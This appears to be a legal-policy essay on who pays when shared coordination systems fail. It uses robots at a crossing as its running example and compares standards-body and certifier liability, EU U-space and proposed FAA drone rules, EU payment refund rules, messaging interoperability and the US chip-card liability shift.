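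When a manufacturer builds exempt code into a commercial product, a person injured by a defect in that code can claim against the manufacturer, but not against the volunteers who wrote it. If a bug lets two requests for the crossing succeed at the same instant, the pedestrian can pursue the company that sold the slot software, even if it did not write the faulty lines. This seems sensible, because the company chose the code, could have tested it for this use, and earns money from which to pay damages. However, the exemption does not protect a maintainer from an ordinary negligence claim under national law.

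### What a certificate promises

Certifiers have a weaker case for protection than people who publish free code, because they invite others to trust their judgment about someone else. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California Court of Appeal case, Mrs Hanberry alleged that she bought a pair of shoes because they carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal, then slipped in them on her vinyl floor the same day and was badly hurt. She also alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. The court allowed her negligence claim to proceed, reasoning that Hearst had lent its reputation to the product for its own profit and so had to take ordinary care before issuing the seal.

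Hearst pointed out that the seal promised only a replacement or refund, but the court held that this did not limit a claim for physical injury. It refused to make Hearst strictly liable, however, because a tester who examines samples cannot guarantee every pair of shoes that leaves the factory. The same court later distinguished *Hanberry* in *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), where the magazine had only carried an advertisement for the product. An agent registry that lists whatever companies submit resembles the magazine in *Walters*. A registry that awards a "verified" badge is closer to Hearst's position in *Hanberry*, especially if it lets customers think that the badge concerns safety.

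A certifier can be liable to an injured person who did not rely on its certification. The Restatement rule that the California Court of Appeal quoted in *Hanberry* covers third parties whom a careless certifier should expect to be put in danger. If Firm A lets its robot pass close to Firm B's because a certifier wrongly declared Firm B's agent safe, a pedestrian between the robots is clearly such a third party.

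Article 13 of the EU's electronic identity regulation, eIDAS, covers liability for "trust services", such as issuing certificates for electronic signatures or websites. A provider is liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by breaching its obligations under the regulation. The injured person must normally prove the intent or negligence. But if the provider is *qualified*, meaning that a national supervisor has approved it after an audit, courts presume fault and the provider has to disprove it. This helps outsiders, who rarely know what went wrong inside a certificate company, but they still have to prove that the breach caused their loss.

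If a provider tells customers in advance what limits apply to the use of its service, and third parties can recognise those limits, it is not liable for damage from uses that exceed them. For example, a certificate might be valid only for purchases under €10,000. A certifier of delivery agents could write "identity only" into each certificate, and Firm A's software could read that before trusting Firm B, but a pedestrian would have no way to read it. The regulation does not specify whether a limit that only the relying companies can see is enough to defeat a bystander's claim.

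One certifier's failure can expose many people at once, as happened with the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011. An intruder broke into its systems and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Browsers trusted DigiNotar, so whoever held the Google certificate could pose as Gmail and read the traffic. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, traced the certificate's use to around 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. The attack came to light at the end of August, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning.

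Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which hurt its honest customers, including Dutch government agencies that had to replace their certificates in a hurry. The company was bankrupt by the end of September. The Iranians whose email was exposed had no contract with DigiNotar, and a legal presumption that it was at fault would have helped them little once it had no money. eIDAS, which the EU adopted three years later, requires qualified providers to have sufficient funds or suitable liability insurance.

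### Would liability drive the volunteers away?

In *N.N.V.*, the blood-bank association's supporters warned the California Court of Appeal that experts would avoid writing standards if they could be sued over them. They said researchers would instead wait for a consensus to form in the journals or for a government agency to act, and patients would get new safeguards later. The court agreed, and added that liability could discourage revisions, since a plaintiff might treat a new standard as an admission that the old one was wrong. Discouraging revisions would be a serious problem for agent protocols, which their maintainers revise often.

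The pool institute's history gives this objection some support. Biddle, Green and colleagues report in *Industry Standards As a Source Of Liability For Trade Associations* that the institute filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2002 to avoid defending several claims over its standards. They advise other associations to use the words "guidelines" or "principles" instead of "standards", and to stress that members must use their own judgment. This is good legal advice, but it could make a coordination protocol more dangerous. A guideline to release a slot "when appropriate" is harder to sue over than one that specifies sixty seconds, but it makes a mismatch like the one in case 3 more likely.

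However, the institute's standards survived. Washington State Register's *WSR 05-03-057* (2005) contains a rule requiring pool owners to conform to a 2003 edition, in the state where the institute had lost to Meneely. This suggests that an industry that needs common rules will find a way to keep writing them, though one surviving standard does not prove that liability is harmless. In the United States, the Volunteer Protection Act also shields unpaid volunteers for nonprofit organisations from most claims of ordinary negligence, but it does not shield the organisations themselves. It is less clear how the Act treats a maintainer whose employer pays for the hours.

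The best argument for holding a standards body liable is that nobody else can correct a faulty standard for everybody. The Court of Appeals of Washington noted that a manufacturer that declared its diving board unsafe for the usual pool would have lost business to competitors that followed the institute's standard. With a protocol, acting alone may not even work. If Firm A decides that slots should last until its robot is across, it gains nothing unless the slot service and Firm B use the same rule. The slot service could still prevent the injury by checking that the crossing is clear, but that would not correct the rule for others.

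Justice Garibaldi, dissenting in *Snyder*, proposed making the association liable only if it had acted in bad faith, because its work resembled a government regulator's. The majority replied that this would give it power without responsibility. The association had made its decision in closed meetings, while regulators have to answer to the public. The narrower rule in *Meneely* is a better compromise: a body becomes liable if it learns that its safety standard is dangerous and fails to change it or warn people. But under this rule a body might avoid commissioning studies for fear of what they would show. Courts can reduce that temptation by also asking what the body should have known.

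### The crossing

In case 1, where the service grants the same slot twice, the standards body is probably not liable if its rules clearly allowed only one robot per slot. If a bug in free scheduling code was the cause, a claim against the company that built the code into its slot software is much more likely to succeed than one against the maintainers, particularly in the EU. In case 2, the pedestrian would have a claim against the certifier only if the certifier had carelessly vouched for how Firm B's agent behaved, and not just for Firm B's identity.

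The standards body is most exposed in Case 3. It undertook to write the rules for requesting and granting slots but did not specify when a slot ends. It could cite *Meyers* and argue that it merely failed to act, but the blood-bank association's fault in *Snyder* was also a failure to recommend something. The danger at the crossing came from systems that followed an incomplete standard in incompatible ways, whereas shallow water was dangerous whatever the pool institute wrote. A court that accepted *King* would probably find a duty, because the firms and the slot service built their systems to the standard and the body knew they would.

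The pedestrian would then have to prove carelessness. Suppose a year earlier an engineer had posted on the project's public issue tracker that a delayed robot could outlast its slot, and the maintainers had closed the report without acting on it. That post would help the pedestrian much as the 1974 study helped Meneely. Without such a warning, the body might argue, as in *N.N.V.*, that experts disagreed. Some engineers could prefer a fixed time limit, so that a broken-down robot does not block the crossing all day, and others could prefer to hold the slot until the robot is across. Both views are reasonable, but the body adopted neither, and either rule would have prevented this collision if everyone had followed it.

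If a jury put 30% of the fault on the standards body, as in *Snyder*, the body's share of the pedestrian's $1 million in damages would be $300,000. If the body were a small nonprofit that could not pay, the pedestrian would bear that loss under several liability, and the other liable defendants would bear it under joint and several liability. If the slot service paid the body's share, a disclaimer in the standard's licence might prevent it from recovering that money from the body, even if the body could pay.

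## The case for certified providers with their own duties: drone traffic rules

Like the robots at the crossing, a delivery drone must keep clear of other companies' machines in a space that none of them owns. The services that coordinate these flights are known as UTM, for uncrewed aircraft system traffic management, and the EU calls its version U-space. The EU requires a company that runs such a service to hold a certificate and meet a list of duties, rather than treating it as a neutral carrier or leaving courts to work out from scratch what it should have done. Drone operators have duties of their own. The United States has proposed something similar. The EU's rules are probably the closest existing model for a slot service, although they are much clearer about each party's duties than about who must pay for harm.

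### From flight plan to warning

Suppose two delivery firms fly over the same suburb and buy traffic services from competing providers. Before take-off, the first firm's software describes its flight as a chain of boxes in the air, each with a start time and an end time. One box might cover the air over a particular street, between 40 and 70 metres up, from 10:02 to 10:04. F3548-21, an ASTM International standard for cooperation between providers, calls this chain an *operational intent*. Two flights conflict if their boxes overlap in both space and time, so a second drone can use the same air at 10:05.

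The first firm's provider now has to find out whether a competitor's customer has already claimed that airspace. Under the standard, it checks a discovery service, which is an index of which provider has a flight in which area and at what time. If the index shows that a competitor has a flight planned nearby, the provider asks the competitor directly for the details. The index does not hold full flight plans, because whoever ran a central database of them could see each firm's routes. Several organisations can run synchronised copies of the index, so no single company has to own it. InterUSS, an open-source project at the Linux Foundation, publishes software for running a discovery service.

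Two providers might run this check at the same time, both find the air empty, and each approve a flight. A slot service could grant the same slot twice in the same way. The standard prevents this with version numbers. Every flight in the index has a number that changes whenever its plan changes. To add a flight, a provider must submit the current numbers of the other flights in that area and period, which it gets by fetching the plans from its competitors. If two providers try to add flights for the same area and period at once, the index accepts the request it processes first and rejects the other because it lacks the new flight's number. The second provider then has to fetch the new plan and check again.

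The index only confirms that a provider has fetched the latest plans. It does not calculate whether two drones would meet, so a provider could submit all the right numbers, get the geometry wrong and approve a dangerous flight. If the index lost an entry, the likely defendants are the organisations that ran it and perhaps the people who wrote its software, but if the provider misread an entry that was there, the provider is at fault.

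When the route is clear, the provider authorises the flight, and the operator asks it to activate the authorisation just before take-off. The provider then compares the drone's reported position with its boxes. If the drone leaves them, the provider marks the flight as nonconforming and notifies other providers with flights nearby, so that they can warn their customers. If the drone cannot return to its plan, the provider publishes the area where it may end up.

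Drones still need their own sensors. Aviation engineers treat planning before the flight as the first of three layers of protection. The second keeps aircraft apart in flight, and the third is a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a collision. If two drones collide when both had permission to fly, then usually both the planning and something else failed, and the injured person may have claims against several companies.

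### What the EU requires of operators and providers

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) turns these steps into legal duties. Since January 2023, it has applied in zones that a member state designates as U-space. It binds drone operators, U-space service providers, and providers of the *common information service*, which distributes shared data such as airspace boundaries and temporary restrictions. People who only write a protocol or maintain its code have no duties under the regulation, so a claim against them still depends on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

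Article 6 requires the operator to request an authorisation before each flight, wait for the provider to confirm activation, and comply with the authorisation, including any changes the provider makes during the flight. The authorisation specifies how far the drone may deviate from its plan, and an operator that cannot stay within those limits must request a new one. Operators must also have procedures for when things go wrong and give them to their providers. Under Article 11(4), an operator that receives traffic information must "take the relevant action to avoid any collision hazard", even if its drone is on its authorised route.

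Under Article 7, the provider is responsible for supplying the services during every phase of the operation. It must exchange safety information with competitors over a common open protocol and handle traffic data without discriminating by sender, receiver or content. It gets no immunity for this neutrality, because it also has to make safety decisions about the flights.

Article 10 governs those decisions. The provider must check each request and accept it if the flight does not intersect in space and time with any other authorisation it has been told of. Special operations, such as police and medical flights, have priority, and the rest are first come, first served. Providers must also agree on how to resolve conflicting requests from different providers' customers. They have to keep checking existing authorisations against new airspace restrictions and nearby crewed aircraft, and change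 or withdraw them if necessary. Each authorisation has a unique number that identifies the flight, the operator and the provider, so an injured person can use it to identify two possible defendants.

Article 13 requires the provider to alert the operator when a drone leaves its authorised path, along with other operators in the vicinity, other providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic units. But Article 3 makes only four services compulsory in every U-space zone: identification, information on airspace limits, flight authorisation and traffic information. Each member state can choose whether to require monitoring under Article 13, even though this is the duty that would do most to protect people after a plan has gone wrong.

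Article 15 lists what a provider must show to get its certificate. Three of the conditions bear directly on compensation:

- It keeps recorded operational data for at least 30 days, or longer if the recordings are pertinent to an accident investigation (15(1)(g)).
- It has arrangements to cover its liabilities, "appropriate to the potential loss and damage" (15(1)(i)).
- If it uses another service provider's services, the two have an agreement that specifies how they allocate liability between them (15(1)(j)).

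The 30-day minimum is short. A pedestrian who spends six weeks in hospital before calling a lawyer may find that the recordings have been deleted, unless someone had already identified them as relevant to an investigation. The second condition sets no minimum amount and does not specifically require insurance, so the protection it gives depends largely on what the national authority accepts. Providers also need net capital in proportion to their costs and risks, and a business plan showing that they can operate for at least twelve months. These conditions should make it less likely that an injured person wins a judgment against a company that cannot pay.

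The third condition is narrower than commentators often assume. It would apply, for example, to a traffic provider that depends on a separate common information provider for airspace restrictions. The two would have to agree in advance who bears the loss if a restriction arrives late. The condition does not apply to the provider's contract with a drone operator. It is unclear whether it applies to competitors that only exchange flight plans, as Article 7 requires, since neither is obviously using the other's services. Article 5 gives operators one protection by requiring providers to publish their terms and conditions, which operators can at least compare before they sign.

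### Can a provider push the risk onto its customers?

Spanish aviation lawyer José Ramírez argues in *When a drone fails in U-space* that certified providers can use their contracts to shift losses to operators, even when the provider is at fault. Technology companies routinely cap their liability, exclude indirect losses and require customers to indemnify them, and Ramírez sees little reason to expect drone traffic companies to behave differently. Operators would have to accept those terms because they cannot fly in U-space without a certified provider's services. Ramírez treats Article 15(1)(j) as the clause that leaves liability to private contracts. On the narrower reading of that clause, his objection is even stronger, because the regulation does not require the operator's contract to address liability at all.

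National law can make the problem worse. Ramírez notes that in many member states operators already face strict or nearly strict liability for damage that aircraft cause on the ground. Suppose a provider's mistake causes most of a $1 million injury. The injured person sues the operator, because that claim doesn't require proof of carelessness, and the operator pays the full $1 million. A court would assign $600,000 of the loss to the provider, but the provider's contract with the operator caps its liability at a year's fees, say $20,000. The operator recovers $20,000 and bears the other $980,000.

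The injured person gets the full $1 million either way, if the operator can pay. But the provider loses only $20,000 from a mistake that cost $600,000, so it may not spend enough on preventing the next one. A regulator's threat to suspend the provider's certificate helps only if the regulator finds out what happened.

Alternatively, Article 6(2) lets an operator provide U-space services to itself, in which case it counts as a service provider and takes on a provider's duties. This might be worthwhile for a company with hundreds of drones, but it would not be for a small firm with five, and small firms most need protection from a bad contract.

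Ramírez also objects that the EU has no common rule on who is liable. He imagines a delivery drone that receives false GPS signals, leaves its route and hits a pedestrian. The traffic provider's monitoring misses the deviation, and the drone's own software fails to order an emergency landing. The pedestrian might have claims against the operator, the remote pilot, the manufacturer, the traffic provider, the common information provider and, in exceptional cases, the state. EU rules generally select the law of the country where the damage occurred, but they don't determine who pays. Depending on the country, the pedestrian might only need to show that the drone hit them, or might have to prove whose software failed, without the flight recorders used to investigate airliner crashes.

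Most of this seems right to me as a reading of the law, but the December 2018 shutdown of Gatwick Airport is a poor example of it.

Ramírez cites the drone sightings reported at Gatwick Airport in December 2018 as a case with no clear path to liability. The sightings closed the airport for 36 hours, affected more than 140,000 passengers and cost an estimated £50 million or more. Nobody ever identified an operator, and no liability rule helps people who cannot find the defendant. U-space providers' duties have the same limit, because they do little about a drone whose owner never registered or asked for permission.

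### One zone, three providers and a lighter plan

European courts have had few chances to settle these questions because hardly anyone uses U-space. Ramírez's *U-space Light* reports that in mid-2026 the EU had one limited U-space area, three certified U-space service providers and three certified common information providers. Member states had found the process complex, costly and slow.

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission and the EU's aviation safety agency announced plans for U-space Light, a simpler framework with three levels. "Pre-U-space", for rural and suburban flights, would include existing traffic systems, such as those in Dublin and the Port of Rotterdam, without changing the regulation. An intermediate level would need amendments, and full U-space would remain for places with dense drone traffic.

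Ramírez supports simplification but worries about liability at the lowest level. If a traffic service there needs no certificate, probably nothing would oblige it to keep records for 30 days or to have cover for its liabilities. An injured person would then have to rely on national negligence law and whatever money the service had. He wants the Commission to set minimum standards for recording flights and to publish guidance, even if non-binding, on how operators, providers and manufacturers should divide liability.

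Non-binding guidance would help only modestly, since a provider with strong bargaining power could ignore it. It would be better to keep two or three of the certificate's conditions at every level. Record-keeping and insurance cost much less than full certification, and an injured person needs both just as much in a suburb as in a city centre.

Ramírez also suggests that uncertainty about liability is one reason for the slow uptake. That may be right, since insurers find it hard to price a risk when they do not know who will bear it. But during the same years certification was expensive and there were doubts about whether providers could make money, and it is impossible to tell from the uptake figures alone how much each factor mattered.

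### What the American proposal would change

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a similar division of duties in a proposal published on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025). The proposed rules cover low-altitude drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight and the third-party services that support them. Part 108 covers operators, and Part 146 covers the service providers, which the FAA calls automated data service providers.

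Part 108 would make the operating company, rather than individual staff, primarily responsible for safety and compliance, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). A delivery company could get a permit for up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each if it avoided the most densely populated areas. A bigger fleet, heavier drones or flights over denser areas would require a certificate, which involves more supervision and a formal safety management system.

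Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025) describes the operator's other duties. The operator would have to use a data service provider to keep its drones safely separated from other aircraft, appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, and record the time, path and purpose of each flight. It would also have to report any loss of control, any failure of the data service, and property damage over $500.

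Under Part 146, a provider would need FAA certification and then a separate authorisation for each service it offers. It would have to manage software changes carefully and keep its test data and revision records. Its data exchanges would have to provide "non-repudiation", which means that a company cannot credibly deny sending a message it sent. If the slot service at the crossing worked this way, it could not credibly deny granting Firm B the slot.

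Providers would also have to tell the FAA about unscheduled outages and unauthorised access to their networks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*. Operators would report failures of the data service too, so the FAA would often receive reports of the same failure from both, and a provider that did not report an outage would risk being exposed by its customers.

According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, an operator could act as its own provider, as in Europe, or contract with another company. If an operator's own system fails, the injured person has one defendant, and the operator has no contract through which to shift the loss. But competitors depend on an operator that is its own provider to check its flights against theirs properly, which is a good reason to hold it to the same standards as an independent provider.

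The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The exceptions include aircraft using airports and aircraft flying over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. Right-of-way rules matter for liability because they help a court decide which party should have yielded when coordination failed and both were entitled to be there, and the standard at the crossing has no such rule.

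Certification would give the FAA power over a provider, but an injured person would still normally have to sue under state law. In such a suit, breach of a safety regulation is often strong evidence of negligence, and in some states it can be enough to establish carelessness. A detailed Part 146 would therefore help the injured person even if it had no rules on compensation, because it would set out what a careful provider does.

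The final rule was due by 7 December 2026. It had not appeared by 3 December, when Ryan reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had been examining it since 10 July. It was also still unclear whether the rule would keep Part 146. Brandon Lint, who works on certification at SkyGrid, a Boeing company that develops these services, argues for keeping it. Without Part 146, he writes, operators would have to build their own data services or do without certified ones. SkyGrid has a commercial interest in the outcome, but Lint is right that Congress has already required something similar. Section 932 of a 2024 law directs the FAA to establish procedures for approving third-party traffic services (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025).

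For now, the FAA approves providers case by case, through letters of acceptance tied to particular waivers, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires providers that detect conflicts or monitor flights to submit a test report from an accepted test harness, which is software that runs a provider's system through set scenarios. The test checks whether the system works, which matters most, but Part 146 would give the public a more complete set of duties to enforce.

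### Eight thousand flights in North Texas

Lint reports that two competing delivery companies, Wing and Flytrex, have flown 8,000 overlapping flights in North Texas without a conflict. They shared their planned flights using the F3548-21 standard. This is good evidence that competitors can coordinate through infrastructure that neither controls.

The record of 8,000 flights without a conflict is weaker evidence that failures are extremely rare. If each flight had an independent 1 in 2,700 chance of a conflict, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 8,000 flights. If services of this type handled 2,000 flights a day, that rate would mean about five conflicts a week. The true rate may be far lower, and most conflicts would not end in a collision, but 8,000 flights are too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 2,700.

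Europe's slow start is awkward for supporters of certification. The EU wrote a complete set of duties first and had only one limited zone by mid-2026, while American companies started flying under waivers and a shared technical standard. This suggests that a regulator could begin with a tested standard, records and insurance, and add the heavier requirements as traffic grows. It doesn't prove that certification slows deployment, because differences in demand and investment may explain much of the gap.

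Companies that exchange flight data also need a contract with each other. American providers use a data-sharing agreement from the Global UTM Association (GUTMA), a trade association for the drone traffic industry. An agreement like this can include liability caps and indemnities, which determine which company ultimately bears a loss. Like the slot service's contracts with its customers, these terms do not limit what an injured person can claim.

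### A certified slot service at the crossing

Suppose the EU's drone rules applied to the crossing, with the slot service as a certified provider and the two delivery firms as operators.

In case 1, the service breaks the equivalent of Article 10 when it accepts the second request for the same slot. Because the rules already require the service to check for overlaps, the pedestrian does not have to persuade a court that a careful service would do so. The European Commission's regulation does not create a claim for damages, so national law would still have to provide one for that breach. The firms could still be liable for smaller shares if their robots received information about each other and neither slowed down.

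The duty to cover liabilities makes a large difference to the pedestrian. Under several liability, if a service with no money bears 60% of the fault, the pedestrian collects only $400,000 of the $1 million. If the service has $250,000 of insurance, the pedestrian collects $650,000, and with $600,000 or more, the full $1 million. A rule that requires "appropriate" cover without naming a figure could produce any of these results.

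An indemnity could still undo much of the effect on the companies. If the contract makes Firms A and B reimburse the service in equal parts, each firm pays $300,000 on top of its own $200,000, and the service pays nothing even though it granted the slot twice. A legislature could prevent this by refusing to enforce indemnities for a provider's own breach of its safety duties, but neither the EU regulation nor certification itself does so.

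In case 2, Firm B's agent enters without a slot, which clearly breaches the operator's duties. The service's position is less clear, because Article 13 requires a provider to warn others when a drone deviates from its authorisation, and Firm B's robot never had one. The service would more likely have to show the robot to Firm A as nearby traffic under Article 11, and Firm A would then have to act on that information. If the service never passed the information on, it could share the blame with Firm B. Firm A could also share the blame if it received the information ten seconds before the collision and kept going.

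The drone rules change case 3 the most. The standard at the crossing does not specify when a slot expires, but a U-space provider must state the permitted deviation with each authorisation. Under that rule, Firm A would have known that its slot lasted a minute, and it would have had to request a new slot once the parked van delayed its robot. If it sent the robot across anyway, Firm A would probably bear most of the $1 million, and the standards body would have a much better defence.

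Article 10 still leaves a gap, because it requires the provider to compare a new request with other authorisations, not with the vehicles' actual positions. Once Firm A's slot had expired, the service could grant the next one to Firm B without breaching Article 10, even if Firm A's robot was still on the crossing. Article 11 would still require the service to show Firm B the robot as nearby traffic, and Firm B would have to act on that. But only Article 13 would require the service to alert Firm B that the robot had overstayed its slot, and Article 13 applies only where the authorities have made monitoring compulsory. A legislature that borrowed these rules for robots on public crossings should make monitoring compulsory from the start.

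## The case for one party paying first: interoperability and payment rules

Drone traffic rules list each party's duties in detail but leave compensation mostly to national law. EU payment law instead requires one specified company to refund the customer almost immediately, and that company can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

This matters most where the law compels access. A bank that chooses a software partner can inspect the partner's accounts, demand an indemnity and refuse the deal. When the law makes the bank open its systems to any licensed rival, the bank can't refuse, and it may have no contract in which to demand anything. The bank will reasonably object to paying for the mistakes of a company it had to admit, but a customer whose money has vanished usually can't tell whose software failed. The same conflict would arise at the crossing if a city made the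 slot service accept every operator whose agent follows the standard.

### A refund by the next business day

Since January 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has required banks to let licensed apps start payments from a customer's account, if the customer agrees. Shoppers can then pay online directly from their bank accounts, without a card. The app does not need a contract with the bank, and the bank can deny it access only for objectively justified reasons, such as evidence of fraudulent access.

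Suppose a customer notices on Monday that €2,000 has left her account through such an app, and tells her bank that she never approved the payment. Under the European Banking Authority's *Article 73*, the bank must refund her by the end of Tuesday, even though the payment started in somebody else's software. She does not have to contact the app or work out what happened.

The bank then seeks repayment from the app. If the app is liable, it must immediately compensate the bank for the refund. The app bears the burden of proving that, within its own "sphere of competence", the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical breakdown. eIDAS places a similar burden on qualified certifiers. Both rules rightly place it on the company that runs the system, because that company has the records of what the system did.

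The app does not have to explain what went wrong elsewhere. If its own records show no fault, the bank normally bears the loss, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank therefore pays first in every case, and is left with the loss when nobody can explain the failure.

PSD2 also aims to ensure that the bank can collect on its claim. An app of this kind cannot get a licence without professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. Otherwise, a bank could prove the app was at fault and still recover little from a start-up with €10,000 in its account.

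### What the new regulation changes

A Payment Services Regulation will replace most of PSD2's rules on refunds. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of the EU and European Parliament reach provisional agreement* (2025). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to the Council voting results that Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date for the final vote. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

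A one-word change in EU payment law could matter a great deal for AI agents. PSD2 requires the app to prove that a payment was *authenticated*, which means roughly that someone used the right credentials. The compromise text of April 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require the app to prove that the payment was *authorised*, which means that the customer agreed to it. A payment made with a stolen password can be authenticated, but under the compromise text a payment is not authorised if a third party started or altered it without the customer's consent, even with the customer's own credentials.

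The text also lets banks delay a refund for up to 15 business days if they have objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence, where PSD2 allowed a delay only for suspected fraud. A bank has to invite the customer to explain what happened before it refuses a refund, and it can't treat silence as proof of guilt.

For the first time, EU law would also make banks refund some payments that customers made themselves. If a fraudster poses as a consumer's own bank, using a phone number or email address that appears to be the bank's, the bank would have to refund the full amount, provided the consumer notifies it promptly and reports the fraud to the police. The Portugal Brief notes that this would not cover a fraudster who poses as a relative, a courier or the police. The distinction is somewhat arbitrary to the victim, but it limits the bank's refunds to frauds committed in its own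 name.

Banks will have to check that the payee's name matches the account number on every transfer. The refund-first rule extends to this check, which several companies perform together. If a faulty check sends money to the wrong account, the payer's bank refunds the payer, then recovers its loss from the payee's bank or the app if either caused the fault.

The other provision applies directly to shared infrastructure. It covers card schemes and technical providers that fail to support *strong customer authentication*, which means confirming a customer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. They are liable for the direct financial damage to the banks and merchants they serve, in proportion to their failure and up to the amount of the transaction. That cap makes sense for payments, because the amount transferred is usually about the size of the harm.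 It would be far too low at the crossing. If a slot costs ten cents, the slot service would owe at most ten cents towards a $1 million injury.

Banks have a fair complaint about a further rule, which forbids them to verify the consent a customer gave to an app, presumably to stop them from using the check to obstruct a rival. They must suspend a payment if they have objective reasons to suspect fraud, but otherwise they will sometimes refund a payment they had no right to question beforehand.

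### American banks and the price of access

The terms of access are still in dispute in the United States. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their own financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share that data, free of charge, with companies the consumer authorises. Forcht Bank sued the same day, according to DLA Piper's *CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025), and in October 2025 a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsiders it.

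The bureau had reopened the rule that August, under new leadership. It asked for comments on fees, on who may act for a consumer and on liability for data breaches, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. A year later it sent a new proposal to the White House for review without making it public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reported that the bureau was considering letting banks charge for data requests after a certain number of free ones.

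The 2024 rule did not change how losses are divided between banks and apps, so existing consumer law and private contracts still determine the split. Fees therefore matter more than they appear to, because a bank that can charge for access can include the cost of unrecovered refunds in the fee. A bank that must give free access and also refund customers first has to spread that cost over its own customers, including those who never use an app.

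Fees can also keep rivals out. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reports that JPMorgan Chase tried to charge data aggregators, the companies that connect apps to banks. JPMorgan cited the cost of its data tools and cybersecurity, while financial technology companies said the fees could put some of them out of business. JPMorgan later reached deals with Plaid, the largest aggregator, and others. A slot service could also cite its costs when charging a small delivery firm, and a regulator would find it hard to tell whether the fee was meant to cover those costs or to keep the firm out.

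### Messaging apps: access with no rule on losses

Article 7 of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires access but doesn't specify who pays if that access causes harm. It applies to messaging services run by *gatekeepers*, very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Meta is one, because of WhatsApp and Messenger. If a smaller messaging service asks, the gatekeeper must connect with it free of charge, so that its users can message WhatsApp users, for example. The gatekeeper must support text messages and files between two people first, group chats within two years of designation, and voice and video calls within four.

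The gatekeeper must publish its technical and general terms and comply with a reasonable request within three months. The connection must preserve the level of security the gatekeeper gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The gatekeeper may also take measures to stop the other service from endangering the integrity, security or privacy of its own, if those measures are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified.

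Suppose a small service connects to WhatsApp and then leaks the messages that WhatsApp users sent to its customers. Article 7 does not specify whom those users can sue. Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation partly fills this gap. Under Article 82, each company responsible for damage from the same processing of personal data is liable for the full damage, and can then recover the others' shares. A company avoids liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible. This is close to joint and several liability with the burden of proof reversed, and is better for the victim than most national negligence law.

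But it protects people against the misuse of personal data. If an agent receives a corrupted message through the connection and sends a robot into a pedestrian, the claim will usually fall under national law, which varies between countries as it does for drone accidents. National contract law will decide most disputes between the two services.

The silence also gives the gatekeeper a reason to be stricter than necessary. A company that isn't sure it can recover a loss will try harder to prevent it, and Article 7 expressly leaves it security restrictions as the means to do so. The gatekeeper might also write a sweeping indemnity into its published terms. Regulators would then have to decide whether a two-person start-up can reasonably promise to cover Meta's losses, a question that a statutory split would have settled.

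### How chip cards moved the losses

American card networks have shown that a liability rule can quickly change the technology businesses use. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copy doesn't work at a terminal that reads chips. For years, American banks were slow to issue chip cards because few shops could read them, and shops were slow to buy chip terminals because few customers had the cards.

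Before October 2015, the bank that issued the card generally bore the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop. From 1 October 2015, the networks' rules put the loss on the side that had not adopted chips:

| Customer's real card | Shop's terminal | Who bears the loss from a counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuing bank |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuing bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | Shop's bank, which usually charges the shop |
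| Chip | Reads chips | Issuing bank |

Cardholders were unaffected because federal law already limited their losses. The rule changed only how the companies divided the loss. Nobody had to investigate who had been careless, so a clerk could settle a dispute by looking up two facts.

Visa reported in 2019 that counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% between September 2015 and March 2019 at merchants that had upgraded to chips, and 62% across all American merchants. The number of locations accepting its chip cards rose from 392,000 to 3.7 million. These figures don't isolate the effect of the liability rule, because the chips themselves reduced fraud and some merchants would have upgraded anyway. Still, the rule gave merchants that hadn't upgraded a fraud bill to weigh against the price of a terminal.

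Criminals moved online, where purchases don't use the chip. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud went up. Online fraud was already growing before the rule change, so the change did not cause all of the increase, but a rule that protects one type of payment will push some fraud to another.

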